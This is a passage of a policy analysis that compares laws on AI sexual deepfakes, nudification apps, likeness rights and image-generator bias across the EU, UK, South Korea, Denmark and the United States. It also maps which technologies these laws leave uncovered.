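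Some countries may be slow to act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The Parliament and Council cite an urgent need to stop these apps. Both points are reasonable, but the uncertainty over bare model weights suggests that a slower process might have produced a clearer text.

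### Making an image

Making a sexual deepfake is a crime in South Korea and in England and Wales, even if the maker never shares it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the English offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. South Korea's rule is in Article 14-2 of its special law on sexual crimes, which it tightened in October 2024.

| | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image without consent | An offence | An offence |
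| Need to prove a plan to share it | No | No, since the 2024 change |
| Asking someone else to make it | A separate offence | No separate offence in this article |
| Possessing or viewing it | Not part of the new offences | Up to 3 years in prison or a fine of 30 million won |
| Maximum penalty for making it | Up to 6 months in prison, a fine, or both | 7 years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |

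The English offence covers pictures of adults, because older laws already cover children. Prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe the person consented. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse.

The English offence of requesting an image fits the requests on the 4chan board well. South Korea's rule also applies to people who view the images. This may reduce demand, but enforcing it requires police to examine what people keep on their devices. Under either approach, images that someone makes privately on a home computer are still hard to detect.

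A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when the creator also makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. Someone who makes such an image for private use and does not share it may therefore fall outside both this directive and the AI Act, though stricter national law could still apply.

### Sharing and hosting in the United States

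The main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, applies when someone publishes or threatens to publish an image, but not when someone only makes one. It covers real intimate images as well as generated ones. Publishing a sexual deepfake can bring up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child.

The Act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Ding and colleagues note that this duty took effect in May 2026 and that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces it. The duty has been in force for only half a year, which is too short to tell how well the deadline works.

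A removal deadline cannot prevent the first viewing, and the speed of generation adds to the problem. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok was making over 6,700 images an hour during the January scandal. At that rate, the number made between a report and the deadline would be

6,700 × 48 ≈ 320,000

A new version of the same picture is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to report it separately.

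Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful images without checking them. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, but it sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no formal right to reply. Supporters can answer that slow checks give strangers more time to copy images of real victims. A penalty for knowingly false requests would address part of the objection without lengthening the deadline.

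Nearly all US states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes, according to a tracker run by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Ding and colleagues read 63 of these laws from 44 states, counting only those that cover everyone. Most of the laws punish individuals who make, request or share the images. Only five, or 7.9%, explicitly address the companies or developers behind the technology.

Even those five take different approaches. California requires social media platforms to provide a way to report sexual deepfakes, while New York lets victims seek a court order requiring websites to remove the images. Tennessee punishes people who produce or distribute software "designed for the purpose" of making the material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Texas makes it an offence to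 create sexual deepfakes but exempts some providers of publicly available AI software.

Tennessee's and Arkansas's laws put different companies at risk. A nudification app that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. A company whose general image generator has poor safeguards could be liable in Arkansas, but probably not in Tennessee, because it didn't design the tool for abuse. The EU ban covers both situations.

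In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law that goes further than the others on apps and websites. It prohibits anyone who controls an app or website from letting users nudify images with it, or nudifying images for them. Ding and colleagues conclude that the law does not cover the underlying models.

### Which technologies the laws miss

The American laws are narrow relative to the 11 categories of technology that Ding and colleagues identify. The table compares these categories with the federal law, the five state laws and Minnesota's later one.

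| Role in the abuse | Technology | Laws that target it |
|---|---|---|
| Making images | Training datasets | None |
| | AI models | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas |
| | Apps, websites and chatbots | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas, Minnesota |
| Sharing images | Platforms and websites | Federal law, California, New York |
| Helping people find tools and images | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None |
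| Keeping services running | Code and model hosts, cloud and other essential services | None |
| Making money | Payment processors | None |

The laws therefore target three of the 11 categories. For the other eight, the table shows that lawmakers have relied on companies to act voluntarily. Those categories can still carry legal duties, since a deepfake forum may also count as a platform and more general laws may apply. In June 2025, San Francisco's city attorney announced the closure of ten nudification sites.

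Some of the neglected companies serve many abusive sites. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification sites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. MrDeepFakes closed in 2025 after an essential service provider cut it off. A rule for these providers could have a large effect, though it would also give infrastructure companies more power over lawful sites.

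In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies asking them to block deepfake tools or stop serving their sellers, but the request created no legal duty. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps from their stores in 2026 after press coverage, and Apple threatened to remove Grok, according to a report that Ding and colleagues cite.

When each model host sets its own rules, users can move banned models to another host. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A law that applied to every large host would make this harder, though it would not cover private file sharing.

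### Rights over a person's likeness

A scam advertisement with a celebrity's face contains no sexual content, so none of the laws above covers it. Denmark and the United States have considered broader laws that would let people object to a realistic digital copy of their face or voice, whatever it shows.

Denmark's bill of October 2026 follows a draft that its government published in 2025. That draft would have amended copyright law to let people object when others shared realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would have lasted until 50 years after death, with exemptions for satire, parody and caricature, among other things. The draft dealt with sharing, so it would not have stopped someone from making a fake in private.

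The US NO FAKES Act is also still a bill. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That version would give people control over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness for life, and their heirs could extend the right for up to 70 years after death. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint and stop matching copies from being reposted. The bill would also create liability for tools designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas.

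The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the bill would push platforms to install filters that cannot distinguish parody from fraud. It also objects that the bill would make it easier to unmask anonymous speakers and would discourage developers from offering general tools. The bill includes exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, and penalties for knowingly false complaints.

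Those exceptions would help a satirist who reaches court. They help less if a platform removes a video during an election and restores it after the vote. Automated matching can cause this because it can recognise a copied clip but not the reason someone posted it. Political imitations often have a legitimate purpose and sexual deepfakes rarely do, so a fast removal system is harder to justify for likeness in general than for intimate images alone.

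### Whether any law reaches biased images

The European rules most relevant to inherited bias, such as a prompt for "an engineer" producing mostly men, are in Article 10 of the AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The laws on sexual images and likeness do not affect this kind of bias.

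High-risk uses include recruitment, education and access to credit, but not ordinary image generation. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

A new Article 4a in the same amendments lets developers of other systems and models process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Parliament and Council state that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

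This could help a developer who wants to label the apparent race of people in training photographs. It is less relevant to an audit of gender in generated pictures, because gender is not one of the EU's special categories of data and a generated face usually doesn't show a real person. The developer would also have to show that the bias was likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. That may be difficult for stock pictures of engineers, because they can reinforce a stereotype without denying any particular person a job.

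A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that can distort their answers. Its introduction criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, apparently a reference to the Gemini episode.

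The order defines a language model by its ability to answer in natural language, so it seems not to cover standalone image generators, though it might cover a chatbot that also makes pictures. It bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A heavy male skew inherited from web pictures involves no such intention, but a hidden instruction to show equal numbers of men and women might. The order could therefore permit the inherited skew but discourage suppliers from correcting it, although a correction that the company discloses to users would be more likely to comply.
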